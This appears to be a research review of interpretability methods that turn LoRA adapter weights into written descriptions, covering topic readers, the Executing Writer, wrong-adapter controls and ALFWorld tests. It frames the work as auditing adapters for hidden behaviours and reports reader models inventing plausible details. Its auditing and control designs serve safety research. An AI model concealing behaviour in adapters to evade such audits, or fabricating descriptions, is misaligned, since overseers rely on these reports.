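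Some of the reader's answers contained details that were wrong or unsupported by the headline. For a headline about a coalition winning the removal of armed officers from schools, the answer described the removal of school uniforms and got a grade of 2. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, the answer added that the race drew over 10,000 spectators, but it still got a 5. The average grade can therefore be high even when some answers contain invented details, especially details that fit the subject.

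Neither reader worked well on the other's adapters. On Qwen3-4B, the topic reader averaged 1.25 on news adapters and the news reader averaged 1.22 on topic adapters, close to the grades for asking the adapted model directly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data and expect more varied data to help. For now, an auditor would have to know what kind of behaviour an adapter contains before choosing a reader.

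The high grades on 100 varied topics are hard to explain as lucky guesses. With only four training adapters, the average grade was 1.19. False alarms are a more serious concern, because every adapter in the first experiment had a topic and the reader never learned to report that there was none. It might well name a topic for an ordinary adapter, but neither evaluation included one.

### Reading the numbers and running the adapter

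Goel and colleagues' reader is attached to a model that runs the adapter's weights, and never receives those weights as input. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reading the weights directly. The task was to recover a skill document, a set of written instructions for work such as code review, from an adapter that had learned it.

The main comparison used rank-8 adapters for Qwen3-8B that another network had generated from the documents. One reader looked up the words closest to the adapter's write directions and retrieved similar instructions from a large collection. A second reader encoded all the adapter's weights as a soft prompt (a series of learned vectors placed before the text) and also received the first reader's words and instructions. A third, the Executing Writer, was an extra adapter trained on top of the adapted model, much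 like Goel and colleagues' reader.

To check whether a reader used the adapter it was given, Swadha and colleagues replaced that adapter with one for a different skill. The percentages are the share of the original's key instructions that appear in the recovered document, averaged over 37 new skills.

| Reader | Correct adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Words and retrieved instructions | 22.3 | 1.6 |
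| Soft prompt, smaller writer | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Soft prompt, larger writer | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| Executing Writer with words and instructions | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| Executing Writer alone | 38.7 | 1.5 |

The last column shows that the soft prompts added nothing. The writer got its information from the accompanying words and instructions, not from the encoded weights. Without that column, the soft prompts would look about as successful as the first reader.

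Swadha and colleagues also measured how much the correct adapter increased the probability of the original document, compared with a wrong one. The difference is

gap = average of [log p(document | correct adapter) − log p(document | wrong adapter)] per token.

Dividing the gain by log 2 converts it to bits. For the soft prompt, it was about one bit per 1,000 tokens, although identifying one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. For the Executing Writer, it was over 5,000 bits. Comparing against the wrong adapter inflates this figure, because that adapter pushes the writer towards another document, but the gain over no adapter was still about 2,000 bits.

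A separate encoder identified each adapter's skill from its weights, picking the right document for all 37 adapters from 237 candidates. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in others. Recognising a document is much easier than writing it, because the candidates already contain the text. Near-copies among the candidates can also inflate retrieval results. Taking the closest training document recovered 26.9% of the instructions overall, but only 15.3% for the 30 skills without near-copies.

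When trained on only eight skills, a soft-prompt reader learned to make full use of the adapter. With thousands of skills, the same kind of reader failed to do so, even on the skills it had trained on. The difficulty therefore seems to be in learning a general translation from weights to text, and the poor soft-prompt results don't show that weights are unreadable. LoRAcles, which Swadha and colleagues cite as related work, trains a model to answer questions about an adapter from its weights.

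### When the document was never in the training data

The Executing Writer did best on adapters that had stored their documents almost word for word. It recovered 90% to 93% of the written instructions from rank-64 adapters that Swadha and colleagues trained to recite 41 documents from outside their collection. When they instead trained adapters only on answers that followed the documents, which is closer to how most adapters learn, the writer recovered 1% to 2%. Even a wrong adapter gave 8.3% on these skills, presumably because some instructions appear in many documents.

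The adapters had learned the behaviour, since attaching them to the base model provided 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the original document in the prompt. The documents recovered from the adapters provided essentially none of that benefit. Failure to recover information from an adapter's weights is therefore poor evidence that the adapter learned nothing.

This seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' success, since their topic adapters also learned from example answers. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. The Executing Writer had trained only on adapters that stored documents, and a version trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered about 7%. Goel and colleagues' reader averaged only 2.32 when trained on 36 adapters, and needed hundreds to reach 4.5. A document of several hundred words is also much harder to recover than a topic.

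For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues tried an agent that needed no special training. The agent ran the base and adapted models on the same tasks, looked for differences and wrote a skill document. The researchers then gave the document to the base model and measured that model's success. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf.

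| What the agent could use | Games won by the base model with the resulting document (%) |
|---|---|
| Base and adapted models | 58.1 |
| Ten expert demonstrations | 58.8 |
| Base model and a wrong adapter | 52.1 |
| Both models, with the task description hidden | 49.6 |
| Only the task description and a score | 11.3 |

The base model won about 25% of the games without a document and 81.3% with the adapter attached. The agent's documents clearly helped, but a document written with the wrong adapter helped nearly as much. The correct adapter's advantage was six points, with a 95% interval from −6 to +18, so it may or may not have helped. A capable language model can work out tasks such as heating a mug without an adapter, and in a longer version, where the agent revised its document based on the games won, the win rate was 65.3% when the agent had the adapter and 67.3% when it did not.

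The adapter made a difference when its behaviour was impossible to guess. One adapter converted commands into configuration files using arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. Documents based on it produced exactly the right file 21.2% of the time, compared with 0% for documents based on wrong adapters. For sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule, the figures were 87.3% and 64.5%.

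Swadha and colleagues also added arbitrary habits to the household adapters. One adapter made the model type "inventory" just before the winning move, and another made it type "look" after first picking something up. The agent's documents stated the correct habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Yet the base model followed the documents' rules in only 0.5% and 5.3% of games, partly because it rarely followed such rules even when told them directly. A correct description can therefore look like a failure when it is judged only by its effect on another model.

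### Four controls for a written description

A description of an adapter can be accurate for reasons unrelated to reading the adapter. Four controls help separate those reasons, and the table shows which the main experiments included.

| Control | Problem it would reveal | Goel and colleagues | Swadha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adapter | The reader responds to random weights | No | No, but they tested some readers without an adapter |
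| Wrong adapter | The answer doesn't depend on this adapter | No | Yes |
| Adapter with no special behaviour | The reader invents a behaviour | No | No |
| Reader's prior knowledge alone | The answer is easy to guess | No | Yes, for the agent |

An untrained adapter usually starts with B set to zero, so it does nothing and the test shows only the reader's output for the base model. A stricter test would fill B with random numbers and scale the update to the size of a trained one.

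The wrong-adapter control can often reuse existing results. For example, Goel and colleagues could grade each of their 100 answers against the other 99 topics to show how often an answer fits an adapter by chance. If a reader receives extra clues, as the soft-prompt reader did, the control should be run twice, once with only the adapter replaced and once with both the adapter and the clues replaced.

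Adapters with no special behaviour matter most for auditing, where they are likely to be the majority. Suppose 50 adapters in a collection of 1,000 have a hidden behaviour. A reader finds 45 of them but also reports one in 30% of the 950 harmless adapters. Only 14% of its 330 reports are correct, even though it would score 90% on a test of the 50 alone. Adding harmless adapters to the training collection, with "nothing unusual" as the correct answer, might help the reader learn when not to report a behaviour.
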